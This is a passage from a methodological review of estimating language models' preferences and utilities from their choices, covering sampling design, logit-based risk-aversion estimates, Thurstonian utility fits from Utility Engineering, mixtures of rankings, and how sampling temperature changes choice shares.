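| $30 or $50 | 12% or 88% | 42% |
| $20 or $60 | 2% or 98% | 7% |

A price list with nine sums from $10 to $90 and 100 samples at each gives a standard error of about $0.71. About 255 samples split between $35 and $45 would give the same standard error. The six sums furthest from $40 use 600 of the 900 samples but supply only 8 per cent of the information. The researcher doesn't know the indifference point at the start, so Buchanan and Foster recommend a broad first wave of questions, then a second wave focused on the choices that proved close in the first. They did not do this themselves because they wanted to ask every model the same questions.

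The standard error also grows in proportion to the spread. A model with a spread of $20 needs 16 times as many samples as one with a spread of $5 for the same precision, even if the researcher widens the range of offers to match. A model with a spread of a few cents gives the same answer every time at almost any offer, so the researcher can't estimate the spread and learns only which two neighbouring offers the indifference point lies between. Bisection works well for such a model, although it can fail badly with a noisy one.

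### Reading probabilities instead of counting answers

Counting answers discards information if the program can report the probabilities from which it drew them. Sun and Zhang compare the two approaches, calling the answer "model choice" and the underlying probabilities "model belief". To measure belief, they find the token that settles the decision, such as the first piece of a brand name after "I would choose". They then divide the probability of each option's token at that step by the total for all the options. A run that would otherwise count as one vote for Pampers might then count as 0.73 of a vote.

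Belief and choice give the same average over many runs if the program samples from the whole vocabulary at a temperature of 1. They match because the belief is exactly the probability of the choice the model is about to make, given the words it has already written. Using the belief removes the noise from sampling that choice, but some noise remains because the earlier words differ from run to run and affect the probabilities. In the diaper experiment, the variance of a single run averaged 0.0046 for belief and 0.1109 for choice, so choice needs about 24 times as many runs for the same accuracy.

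Sun and Zhang also estimated how strongly demand responded to price. Their benchmark was the estimate from all of GPT-4o's choices at 13 of the prices, not the behaviour of real shoppers. To get within 10 per cent of that benchmark 95 per cent of the time, they needed five runs per price with belief and 93 with choice. Getting within 5 per cent as often took 16 runs with belief and 383 with choice. With one run per price, the average estimate was −0.468 from belief and −8.754 from choice, against a benchmark of −0.463. The extreme average for choice probably comes from sets of answers in which the model switched brands exactly once. A vertical step fits such answers perfectly, so the estimation program keeps making the curve steeper.

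If a model answers with a single token, no earlier words can vary, so one run gives the exact probability of each answer. The two log-odds at $35 and $45, which took 100 samples to estimate, can be calculated from two runs. If a model reasons at length, the reasoning has usually determined the answer before the model states it. The answer token's probability then reveals little more than the answer itself, and the researcher has to count answers over many runs again. Sun and Zhang add that the reasoning may be hidden from users, and that when a model weighs both options in writing, it is hard to say which token determined the answer.

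Access to the probabilities is also uncertain. Sun and Zhang obtained them for GPT-4o through OpenAI's API in 2025. A year later, Buchanan and Foster wrote that neither OpenAI's API nor Anthropic's provides them, but did not explain the discrepancy. They instead sampled GPT-4o 20 times per question.

### Why the softmax rule is a random utility model

In studies of people, using the logistic curve assumes a particular distribution of noise. In a random utility model, each choice maximizes a fixed utility plus a random term, and the shape of the curve depends on the distribution of the random terms, which nobody can observe. Louis Thurstone's older model uses the normal distribution and gives a slightly different curve.

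Buchanan and Foster prove that for a language model the logistic form needs no such assumption. For two options, the argument starts by writing each option's total as

total = logit + temperature × random term

The random terms are independent draws from the Gumbel distribution, in which the probability of a value below z is e^(−e^(−z)). Option A wins if B's random term exceeds A's by less than the logit gap (A's logit minus B's) divided by the temperature. The difference between two independent Gumbel draws follows the logistic distribution, so

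probability of A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(logit gap ÷ temperature)))

That is the softmax rule for two tokens, and the same result holds for the whole vocabulary. The economist Daniel McFadden introduced this model for human choices in the 1970s.

An open model's logits thus take the place of the fixed utilities, but they give utility differences only up to scale. Buchanan and Foster assume that the difference between two options' logits equals the difference between their utilities times a scale parameter, κ. If the $40 chooser's utility is in dollars, κ is 0.2, since each dollar adds 0.2 to the log-odds at a temperature of 1. Doubling every utility and halving κ would not change the logits. A researcher can therefore say that one utility difference is twice another only if κ is the same for both questions.

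### Risk aversion in twelve models

Buchanan and Foster applied this to portfolios described by an expected return and a standard deviation. They tested seven open models, from Google, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba, and five closed ones, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Expected returns ran from 2 to 18 per cent and standard deviations from 10 to 55 per cent, for a total of 170 portfolios. To estimate the models' attitudes to risk, they used only pairs in which the portfolio with the higher return was also riskier, and they asked every question in both orders.

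They assume that the utility of a portfolio is

V = μ − β × (σ² + μ²)

where μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in percentage points. The sum in brackets is the second moment, the average of the squared return. A positive β means that the model is risk averse, a β of zero means that it cares only about the expected return, and a negative β means that it seeks risk.

Suppose a cautious portfolio has a return of 8 per cent and a standard deviation of 15 per cent, and a bold one has a return of 14 per cent and a standard deviation of 30 per cent. Their second moments are 289 and 1,096. The bold portfolio's return is 6 percentage points higher and its second moment is 807 higher, so a model is indifferent between the two if its β is 6 ÷ 807, or about 0.0074. A model with a lower β prefers the bold portfolio, and one with a higher β prefers the cautious one.

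For the open models, the researchers regress the logit gap on the differences in return and second moment. The coefficient on return is κ and the coefficient on the second moment is −κβ, so dividing the second by the first and changing the sign gives β. Each question needs only one run in each order, because the logits are the same every time.

For the closed models, they counted answers and fitted a logistic curve by maximum likelihood, as for the $40 chooser but with two variables instead of one. They presented 400 pairs in both orders and sampled 20 answers for each order, giving 16,000 answers per model. Temperature rescales both coefficients equally, so it cancels out of β. Either method works only if return and risk vary separately across the questions. If every extra point of return came with the same increase in the second moment, no amount of data could distinguish a model with small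 weights on both from one with large weights that nearly cancel.

All twelve models were risk averse. The estimates of β ranged from 0.0031 for Alibaba's Qwen 3 (8B) to 0.0114 for Mistral's Ministral 3 (8B), a nearly fourfold difference. These values fall on opposite sides of 0.0074, so in the example above Qwen prefers the bold portfolio and Ministral prefers the cautious one. How often each model chooses the portfolio it prefers also depends on κ. According to the formula, Qwen would take the bold portfolio in 75 per cent of samples and Ministral in 42 per cent. Ministral's split is closer to even because its κ is only about a third as large as Qwen's. Someone who saw just a few of Ministral's answers might not notice that it favours the cautious portfolio.

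### From a fitted formula to a utility

The proof about the softmax rule does not show that a language model has preferences, because it holds for every set of logits. In the earlier example, the logits after "The dog chased" were 2.0 for "cat" and 1.0 for "ball". By the same theorem, the program acts as if it got one more unit of utility from writing "cat" than from writing "ball". We would not conclude from this that it prefers cats, since the difference only shows that "cat" is the more likely continuation.

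The logits can measure the utility of portfolios only if they depend on the portfolios in a consistent way. The evidence for this from Buchanan and Foster is fairly good. When one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, every model favoured it every time, once the two orders were averaged. When a model ranked A above B and B above C, it also ranked A above C at least 95 per cent of the time, except for Claude 4.5 Haiku, which did so 86 per cent of the time. But the logits also responded to the order of the options and to the presence of a clearly worse third portfolio, neither of which should matter.

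The measurement also requires κ to stay the same across questions, and a comparison in the appendix suggests that it doesn't. For the main estimates, Buchanan and Foster selected pairs with large and varied differences in return and risk, which make the regression more precise. They then repeated the estimation for the open models with random pairs from the same range. R² in the table is the share of the variation in the logit gaps that the formula explains.

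| Model | κ, selected pairs | κ, random pairs | β, selected pairs | β, random pairs | R², selected pairs | R², random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.249 | 0.335 | 0.0079 | 0.0080 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 1.482 | 2.027 | 0.0045 | 0.0047 | 0.98 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.039 | 0.041 | 0.0091 | 0.0096 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.162 | 0.202 | 0.0048 | 0.0051 | 0.94 | 0.61 |
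| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.098 | 0.129 | 0.0114 | 0.0100 | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.311 | 0.457 | 0.0031 | 0.0031 | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.632 | 0.873 | 0.0033 | 0.0030 | 0.94 | 0.63 |

The scale parameter was 7 to 47 per cent higher with random pairs for all seven models. A likely reason is that the logit gap grows less than proportionally as the utility difference widens, so pairs with large differences give a flatter line on average. If so, a logit gap of 4 represents more than twice the utility difference of a gap of 2, and the gaps are not an exact cardinal measure. The estimates of β changed by at most 12 per cent, because β is the ratio of two coefficients and a common change in scale cancels. The lower R² is harder to interpret, because widely spaced pairs give any roughly correct formula more variation to explain and so raise R² even if the formula fits no better. Still,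 with random pairs the formula leaves 29 to 52 per cent of the variation in the logit gaps unexplained.

The formula also gives strange results outside the range of the experiment. It implies that Qwen 3 (8B) would value a portfolio with an average return of 10 per cent and a standard deviation of 30 per cent as much as a sure return of about 7 per cent. Ministral would accept a sure loss of about 1.3 per cent to avoid the same portfolio. The formula also implies that Ministral's utility peaks at a return of 44 per cent, so Ministral would prefer a sure 44 per cent to a sure 60. Buchanan and Foster offered no sure returns, so their data can't rule these preferences out. The quadratic curve is more plausibly a local approximation, as it often is in studies of human investors.

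A β estimated from one-token answers also may not hold when the model reasons before answering. When Buchanan and Foster had four of the models explain their reasoning first, β fell from 0.0091 to 0.0050 for Llama 3.1 (8B) and from 0.0114 to 0.0065 for Ministral, but rose for Gemma 2 and Qwen 3 (8B). All four remained risk averse, but their order changed, with Gemma 2 now the most cautious. Rewording the prompt could also change β substantially.

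These results support the weak claim that a utility function summarises a model's choices when the portfolios are in this range and the answers are one token long, but they give little support to the strong claim that the utility is the model's own. Much writing about investing treats risk as a drawback to weigh against return, so a model that had only learned to continue such writing would also produce a positive β.

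### When one choice share fits two levels of risk aversion

To avoid an identification problem, Buchanan and Foster chose a utility in which β multiplies the second moment. Apesteguia and Ballester (2018) warn in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* that the standard combination of random utility and a curved utility function can make risk aversion impossible to identify. The problem affects the family of curves with the single parameter *r* that researchers often apply to price lists.

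The opening example in Apesteguia and Ballester's working paper (2015) is a choice between a sure $5 and a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of $1 and a 10 per cent chance of $60. A subject whose risk aversion, *r*, is below 0.19 prefers the gamble, and anyone more risk averse prefers the $5. The probability of taking the gamble should therefore fall as *r* rises. In the logit model with a scale of 1, it falls only until *r* reaches 0.75 and then rises. An *r* of 0.5 and an *r* of 1.15 both imply that the subject takes the gamble in about 24.5 per cent of samples, so observing that share can't distinguish a moderately cautious subject from a very cautious one, however many samples there are.

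This happens because a high *r* shrinks the utilities of all the prizes towards zero. The gap between the two options shrinks with them while the random terms stay the same size, so the model predicts that an extremely cautious person will choose almost at random. The resulting bias can be considerable. For 253 people in an earlier experiment, Apesteguia and Ballester estimated an *r* of 0.66 with the standard model and 0.75 with an alternative that puts the randomness in *r* itself. For the most risk-averse people in the sample, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87.

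The alternative always avoids the problem, but it is not an obvious choice for a language model, since the softmax rule already fixes how the randomness enters. Choosing a utility function for which the gap between the riskier and the safer option always falls as risk aversion rises also avoids the problem. The quadratic formula has this property because the gap in V is the difference in return minus β times the difference in second moment, so each unit increase in β lowers the gap by the same amount. A researcher who fits *r* to a language model's answers has no guarantee that the gap always falls as risk aversion rises.

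A parameter can be identifiable in principle and still be hard to estimate. In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) studied a softmax model of a chooser whose utilities and beliefs about probabilities are both unknown. In simulations with known parameters, the choices gave a good estimate of how sharply the chooser responded to expected utility. They gave little information about the beliefs and utilities separately, because a chooser may pick a gamble either from optimism about winning the prize or from valuing the prize more. Including choices with stated probabilities made the utilities identifiable in theory, but for the same total number of choices it narrowed their intervals by less than 1 per cent. Buchanan and Foster's task avoids part of this difficulty by stating the return and risk of each portfolio, unlike a question such as whether to invest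 in a friend's restaurant.

### A test on a known utility

The best check on any of these estimators is to apply it to a chooser whose utility is known. This is impossible with people, but researchers can train a language model to follow a chosen utility formula. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3.1 (8B), whose original β was 0.0091. The target β was 0.0001 for one copy, which is almost neutral towards risk, and 0.0045 for the other. For each pair of portfolios, they calculated the logit gap that the formula implied and adjusted the model's weights to bring its actual gap closer to that value. They then estimated β from pairs not used in training.

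| Target β | Estimated β | Standard error | 95% interval from the standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.000087 | 0.000003 | 0.000081 to 0.000093 |
| 0.0045 | 0.004560 | 0.000017 | 0.004527 to 0.004593 |

Both targets lie outside the 95 per cent confidence intervals implied by Buchanan and Foster's standard errors, although they write that both lie inside. The lower target is more than four standard errors from its estimate and the higher one about three and a half, too far for rounding to explain.

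The mistake matters less than it seems to. The logits are the same on every run, so the standard errors reflect how far the model's logit gaps depart from the formula, not sampling noise. A miss of several standard errors may mean either that the estimator is slightly biased or that the training stopped a little short of its target and the estimator correctly measured what the model had learned, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

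The errors in β are about 13 per cent for the lower target and 1 per cent for the higher one, but the 13 per cent error has less effect in practice. Across the portfolios in the main experiment, the lower target's error of 0.000013 changes the comparison between two portfolios by at most about 0.04 percentage points of return, while the higher target's error of 0.00006 can change it by up to 0.2 points. The estimator also recovered the scale parameter, κ. Three versions of the nearly neutral model, trained with a κ of 1, 2 and 4, gave estimates of 1.001, 2.003 and 3.991.

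So the estimator works when a model's logits follow the quadratic formula, and the training carries over to portfolios the model has not seen. But the training fitted the logits to the same formula that the estimator assumes. That formula explains more than 99 per cent of the variation in the fine-tuned models' logit gaps, compared with 89 per cent in the original model. We therefore can't tell from this test whether the formula describes an ordinary model's preferences, or how the estimator performs when it doesn't. A harder test would train a model on a different utility function, such as one that weights losses more heavily than gains, and check whether the fitted β still predicts its choices between new portfolios.

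## Fitting one utility scale to many outcomes

The methods described so far all depend on varying a quantity, such as a price, a probability or the risk of a portfolio. Outcomes like "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property" have no such quantity. To place such outcomes on a single scale, Mazeika and colleagues have a language model choose between many pairs of them, then find the utilities that best account for its choices.

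### The Thurstonian model

Their statistical model goes back to a paper that Louis Thurstone published in 1927. It treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. In each sample, the chooser draws one utility for each option and picks the option with the higher draw. If the draws are independent,

probability of x over y = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²))

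Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. It equals 0.5 at zero, 0.84 at 1 and 0.98 at 2. The chooser therefore picks the outcome with the higher mean more than half the time, and more often as the gap between the means grows relative to the noise.

Suppose a language model chooses between a kayak, a horse and an apartment in New York, and σ is 1 for all three. It picks the horse over the kayak in 76 per cent of samples. Since Φ(0.71) is 0.76, the horse's mean must be 0.71 × √2, or 1, above the kayak's. It picks the apartment over the horse in 92 per cent of samples, which puts the apartment's mean 2 above the horse's. With the kayak at zero, the utilities are 0, 1 and 3. The formula then predicts that the model will pick the apartment over the kayak in 98 per cent of samples. If the actual share is 85 per cent, no three means reproduce all three shares. A fitting program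 therefore starts from arbitrary values and adjusts them until the predicted shares are as close as possible to the observed ones.

Mazeika and colleagues also let σ differ between outcomes. The table shows how much this can change the shares when the means stay at 0, 1 and 3.

| Choice | σ = 1 for all three | σ = 3 for the apartment, 0.5 for the others |
|---|---|---|
| Horse over kayak | 76% | 92% |
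| Apartment over horse | 92% | 74% |
| Apartment over kayak | 98% | 84% |

With three outcomes, this version has four free parameters to fit three shares, one per pair, so a good fit means little. With 500 outcomes, it has 998 free parameters to fit 124,750 shares, so a good fit is much less likely to happen by accident.

The zero and the unit are arbitrary here too, because adding 5 to every mean, or doubling every mean and every σ, changes no probability. Zhou and Ackerman set the average utility to zero. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) fits utilities to 12,500 comparisons among 500 concepts and sets every σ to 1. A gap of 1 between two means then always corresponds to the higher one being chosen 76 per cent of the time, so a language model that answers more consistently gets more widely spread utilities, whether or not it values anything more strongly.

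The zero also doesn't separate good outcomes from bad ones, because pairwise choices alone don't determine where that boundary lies. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), a review of evidence on whether language models have good and bad experiences, describes how Ren and colleagues used an additional technique to locate an absolute zero, which lets them call a utility positive or negative.

### How *Utility Engineering* applied the model

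In *Utility Engineering*, published in February 2025, Mazeika and colleagues used 500 outcomes, each described in a sentence. Some were gifts to the model, such as a kayak or $500,000, and others were events, such as an asteroid impact or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. The researchers showed the model two outcomes at a time and asked, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The model had to answer "A" or "B". For most experiments, they sampled each prompt ten times at a temperature of 1.0 and averaged over both orders of the options. The temperature setting made little difference to the means.

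The main results cover 18 open models and five closed ones, all from 2023 and 2024. The closed models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2. The open ones came from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and OLMo families.

Asking about all 124,750 pairs would take a lot of computation, so the researchers began with a random set in which every outcome appeared equally often. After fitting the utilities, they asked about a batch of new pairs whose outcomes had similar mean utilities and had appeared in few comparisons. They then fitted the utilities again and repeated the process. Close pairs are informative for the same reason as offers near an indifference point. With the same number of questions, utilities fitted this way predicted choices more accurately than utilities fitted to randomly chosen pairs.

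Larger models gave more coherent answers. In randomly sampled sets of three outcomes, the probability of a cycle, the pattern that makes a money pump possible, fell below 1 per cent for the largest models, compared with 25 per cent for random answers. The fitted utilities also predicted the choices of larger models more accurately, and probes could recover these utilities from the models' internal activity. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

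Later studies found similar coherence in newer models. In December 2025, Autenrieth (2026, *How AI Systems Think About Education*) had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 choose between pairs of 144 teaching scenarios, sampling each of the 10,296 pairs ten times. Only 22 of 10,000 sets of three scenarios contained a cycle, and the fitted utilities agreed with the model's choice in 92.79 per cent of pairs. He measured agreement on the same pairs he used for the fit, but the fit had only 286 free parameters, so overfitting probably explains little of the result. In Zhou and Ackerman's replication, accuracy on held-out pairs was above 85 per cent in all 28 fits. Ren and colleagues asked models about conversations, including clerical tasks and attempts to get around a model's safety rules, instead of hypothetical events. *Do bots feel bad?* reports that coherence again seemed to increase with model size.

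### Why accuracy doesn't establish distances

For each pair of outcomes, Mazeika and colleagues count a prediction as correct if the language model usually picks the outcome with the higher mean utility. Even perfect accuracy on this measure would establish only how the outcomes rank. Utilities of 0, 1 and 3 for the kayak, the horse and the apartment give the same accuracy as 0, 1 and 1.01, or 0, 1 and 1,000.

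Accuracy can also be high when the ranking is crude. Suppose a model's choices follow a perfect ranking, but a researcher knows only which fifth of the ranking each outcome belongs to. She can predict every choice between outcomes in different fifths, which make up about 80 per cent of the pairs. If she guesses on the rest, she will be right about 90 per cent of the time overall. Autenrieth's scenarios came in three versions, which followed a teaching principle, contradicted it or did neither. If GPT-5.1 always preferred versions that followed the principle to neutral ones, and neutral ones to those that contradicted it, those labels alone would give an accuracy of about 84 per cent. The reported 92.79 per cent is higher, but the improvement is much smaller than a comparison with the 50 per cent expected from guessing would suggest.

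Most of his data also provide little information about how far apart two outcomes are in utility. GPT-5.1 gave the same answer all ten times for 7,606 pairs, or 74 per cent. If σ is 1, ten identical answers make a gap below about 0.9 unlikely, but they fit a gap of 3 almost as well as a gap of 16. Another 1,018 pairs split evenly, so only 16 per cent show a moderate preference. The fitted utilities nonetheless run from −9.65, for portraying Western culture as superior, to 6.62, for adapting automatically to a visual impairment. The spacing at the ends of such a scale depends heavily on the assumed noise distribution. A 99.9 per cent share implies a gap 4.4 times as wide as a 76 per cent share does on the normal curve, and 6 times as wide on the logistic curve.

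Even with more samples, the fit can overstate the difference in utility between two outcomes. Anyone who likes money will choose $500,010 over $500,000 every time, even though the extra $10 adds almost no utility. Under the Thurstonian formula, these unanimous choices imply a large utility gap, because the formula assumes that the two utilities vary independently. In fact, anything that makes $500,000 more attractive also makes $500,010 more attractive. A choice share measures how reliably a chooser picks one outcome over another, which can differ greatly from how much more the chooser values it.

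Forced choice can also hide indifference. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" as well as choosing an option. Each model gave one of these neutral answers to between 48.2 and 100 per cent of the questions about its stated preferences. This suggests that many of the clear preferences in a fitted scale would disappear if the prompt allowed neutral answers. The forced choices could still be meaningful, since someone can say "it depends" and yet choose consistently when required to pick.

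### Tests that could establish them

One test of the scale is to predict exactly how often the model will choose each option in pairs left out of the fit. In the example, the scale predicted that the model would choose the apartment over the kayak 98 per cent of the time. A result of 85 per cent would be evidence against the distances between utilities, although the higher utility would still predict which option the model chose more often. If the predictions match the results, the scale is a good summary of how reliably the model chooses, but the $500,010 example shows that this may not be enough.

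Lotteries provide better evidence because they can separate scales that share a ranking, as in the example of the traveller's three cities. If the kayak, the horse and the apartment have utilities of 0, 1 and 3, a one-in-three chance of the apartment, and otherwise the kayak, should be as good as the horse. If the utilities are 0, 1 and 1.01, the chance of the apartment would have to be 99 per cent. A researcher can therefore check the pairwise scale with the probability-equivalent method. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) sets out Continuity and Independence, the conditions that distinguish a cardinal scale from a ranking, as tests for language models.

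Mazeika and colleagues ran a version of this test by fitting utilities to lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, as they did for other outcomes. They then compared each lottery's utility with the expected utility of its prizes. The average difference between the two was smaller for models with higher scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. They found the same trend when models had to estimate the probabilities themselves. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was roughly the expected utility over the possible candidates.

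This is the paper's best evidence for a cardinal scale, because a ranking alone wouldn't produce it. But the average error can be small even if the model ignores the probabilities, as long as the prizes have similar utilities. The fitted utilities range from roughly −3 to 3. If two prizes differ by 0.4, placing an even lottery anywhere between them gives an error of at most 0.2. Lotteries over prizes with very different utilities, at several different probabilities, would be a harder test.

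The paper's most striking claims concern exchange rates between goods, such as lives saved in different countries. For each good, the researchers fit a curve to the utility of N units:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

*Utility Engineering* fits a curve relating the quantity of each good to its utility, excludes goods that the curve fits poorly, and then calculates how many units of one good have the same utility as a given number of another. By this method, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life and ten Christian lives for one atheist life.

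If two curves have the same slope a, the exchange rate is *e* raised to the power (difference in b)/a. Small errors in utility can therefore become large errors in the rate. With a slope of 0.5, a difference of 1.15 gives a rate of ten, and an error of 0.2 in the difference changes the rate to about 15 or 7. If the slopes differ, the rate also depends on how many lives are at stake.

An exchange rate is an indifference point, so researchers could check it without assuming anything about distances on the utility scale. They could vary the number of American lives offered against one Japanese life and see whether GPT-4o's choices split evenly near ten. Because the prompt presents the options as pieces of news, even an accurate rate would only describe which news GPT-4o prefers, not how it would allocate medical care.

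### Several orderings instead of one

The Thurstonian model treats contradictory answers as noise around a single scale. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, propose instead that a language model's answers mix several internally consistent rankings. They suggest this mixture could come from training on text by millions of authors with incompatible values.

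The study tested seven open models on four tasks with 50 items each. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two American cities had more inhabitants and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. The car dilemmas came from the Moral Machine experiment, which had also collected human answers. Each of the 1,225 pairs in a task appeared in four wordings and both orders, with random letters as labels.

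The researchers first tested for strong stochastic transitivity. If x beats y and y beats z, each in at least half the samples, this condition requires x to beat z at least as often as the winner did in the more one-sided of those two comparisons. Any single utility scale satisfies it if the noise has the same distribution for every outcome. They measured how far the choices fell short of the condition on average and simulated how large that shortfall would be by chance. Even with the wording and order fixed, the shortfall was larger than chance would explain for every combination of model and task they list. The median excess ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 on city populations to 9.24 for OLMo 3 on the car dilemmas.

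Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single utility can explain the answers, however noisy it is. The test doesn't fully support this, because it assumes the same noise for every outcome. In the last column of the kayak table, the horse beats the kayak in 92 per cent of samples and the apartment beats the horse in 74 per cent, but the apartment beats the kayak in only 84 per cent. That violates the condition, yet all three shares come from one scale with unequal noise, as in *Utility Engineering*. But unequal noise can't produce a true cycle like the one Chawla and colleagues report in GPT-OSS 20B. The model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

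A mixture of rankings can produce cycles. Suppose one third of a model's samples follow the ranking horse, kayak, apartment, another third follow kayak, apartment, horse, and the rest follow apartment, horse, kayak. Then the horse beats the kayak, the kayak beats the apartment, and the apartment beats the horse, each in two thirds of samples. The best single scale gives all three the same utility and predicts even splits. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) points out more generally that the averaged choice probabilities of several Thurstonian choosers need not fit one Thurstonian model.

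Chawla and colleagues fit a model in which each answer begins with a random draw from up to five rankings, some of which may be more likely than others. With a certain probability, the answer is then a coin toss. Otherwise it follows the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-odds of choosing x over y equal the difference between their scores in the drawn ranking. The next table gives the effective number of rankings, which is 1 if one ranking accounts for every answer and 5 if all five are equally common. An asterisk marks fits that did not converge well.

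| Model | Car dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

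The values close to 5 are uncertain because the method recovered up to four rankings well from simulated data but was less reliable with five.

Chawla and colleagues tested whether the extra rankings improved predictions by repeatedly setting aside a fifth of the pairs and comparing the squared errors on those pairs. This is a stricter test than accuracy because it scores the predicted probabilities. The mixture did at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry ranking in most cases. The gains were largest for half-lives and the car dilemmas, and small or absent for jokes and city populations. They plot the gains but don't state their average size. They also didn't compare the mixture with a Thurstonian model that has a separate σ for each outcome, so the study doesn't show that the mixture predicts better than the method in *Utility Engineering*.

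### One scale or a mixture

The case for one scale is strongest for large models. Cycles were rare in GPT-5.1 and in the largest models that Mazeika and colleagues tested, and the mixture fit found only one ranking for Gemma 4 on three of the four tasks. The mixture of rankings leaves some contradictions unexplained. On half-lives, OLMo 3 had one of the largest excess shortfalls, at 7.71 percentage points, but the fit found only one ranking. On jokes, the fit found several rankings for five of the seven models, but they barely improved the predictions.

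The mixture's main advantage is that it can reproduce cycles, and it predicted better on two of the four tasks. It also fits the finding that models that reason before answering can reach different conclusions in different samples. But the rankings may not represent values. Two of the rankings inferred for DeepSeek-R1 place Denver third by population and the most common one places it 41st, which is more plausibly confusion about Denver than a difference in values. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that correlated noise could produce similar patterns and that they have no independent evidence for the rankings they infer.

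Both accounts may be right about the questions they are based on. The 500 outcomes in *Utility Engineering* range from an asteroid impact to a gift of $500,000, and almost any two sensible rankings would order most pairs the same way. The 50 people in the car dilemmas are much more alike, so small differences between rankings matter more.

If the mixture account is right, a utility gap can reflect how often a model uses each ranking rather than how strongly it prefers one outcome. In the car dilemmas, the fit attributed 59 per cent of human answers to a ranking that protects children and pregnant women, and 26 per cent to one that protects doctors and executives. A language model with the same mixture might strongly prefer to save a child in most samples and an executive in the rest. A single scale would represent these strong, conflicting preferences as a moderate preference for the child.

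Asking two questions in the same conversation could help distinguish the accounts. If the model uses one ranking throughout the conversation, it should be more likely to choose to save a pregnant woman after choosing to save a child. The researcher would also have to show that the model wasn't just matching its previous answer.

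## What sampling temperature changes

Every choice share depends on the sampling temperature. If a model answers with a single token, temperature changes how consistently it chooses but not its indifference point. If the model reasons before answering, temperature can also change the indifference point.

### One-token answers

Dividing both logits by the temperature also divides the gap between them. With a logit gap of 0.5 in favour of the sure sum, a model takes it in 73 per cent of samples at a temperature of 0.5, 62 per cent at 1 and 56 per cent at 2. With a gap of zero, it takes each option half the time at any of these temperatures. The $40 chooser's gap grows by 0.2 with each dollar, so its choices would look like this:

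| Sure sum | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | 0% | 2% | 12% | 27% |
| $35 | 0% | 12% | 27% | 38% |
| $40 | tie | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| $42.50 | 100% | 73% | 62% | 56% |
| $50 | 100% | 98% | 88% | 73% |

The fitted indifference point is $40 at every temperature, while the spread is $5 times the temperature. A smaller spread can make the estimate more precise, but only if the offers are close to the indifference point. With 50 samples at $35 and 50 at $45, the standard error is about $0.77 at a temperature of 0.5, $1.13 at 1 and $2.06 at 2. With offers of $30 and $50, the standard errors are $1.88, $1.54 and $2.26. The estimate is then less precise at 0.5 than at 1, because at 0.5 nearly all the answers at each offer are the same.

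At temperature 0 the curve becomes a step. A bisection search then works as intended, whereas at higher temperatures one unlucky answer can ruin it. But the answers no longer show how strong a preference is, since a chooser with a spread of $5 and one with a spread of $50 would answer identically. This matters more for outcomes that can't be varied, such as the kayak, the horse and the apartment. The distances between their fitted utilities come from how often the model picks each one, so at temperature 0 only the ranking remains.

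The formula applies to one prompt at a time. Researchers often average over several versions of a question, and changing the temperature can then reverse the overall result. Suppose two versions have a gap of 0.5 in favour of the sure sum and a third has a gap of 4 in favour of the gamble. At temperature 0, the model takes the sure sum 67 per cent of the time across the three versions. At temperature 1, it takes the sure sum 62, 62 and 2 per cent of the time, an average of 42 per cent. Averaging the log-odds instead of the shares avoids this reversal. Averaging the shares over the two orders of the same question also avoids it if the two orders shift the log-odds by equal amounts in opposite directions.

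Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, varied the temperature of three open models that answered with a single letter. The models played a two-player game with simultaneous choices. In one version, the first player, Row, earns $400 if the choices are Top and Left, $200 if they are Bottom and Right, and $100 otherwise. The other player, Column, earns $100 in those first two cases and $200 otherwise, so Row wants one of those two outcomes and Column wants to avoid both. Foster changed the size of Row's top prize, the scale of all the prizes, and the letters and order of the actions, which gave 216 prompts. Each model answered each prompt 40 times at each temperature.

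| Model | Temperature | Average share of the less common answer | Prompts with at least 95% the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 (27B) | 0.25 | 9.3% | 122 |
| Qwen3.8 (27B) | 1.25 | 31.4% | 2 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.25 | 1.5% | 201 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 1.5 | 6.9% | 152 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 0.25 | 18.4% | 75 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 1 | 36.1% | 0 |

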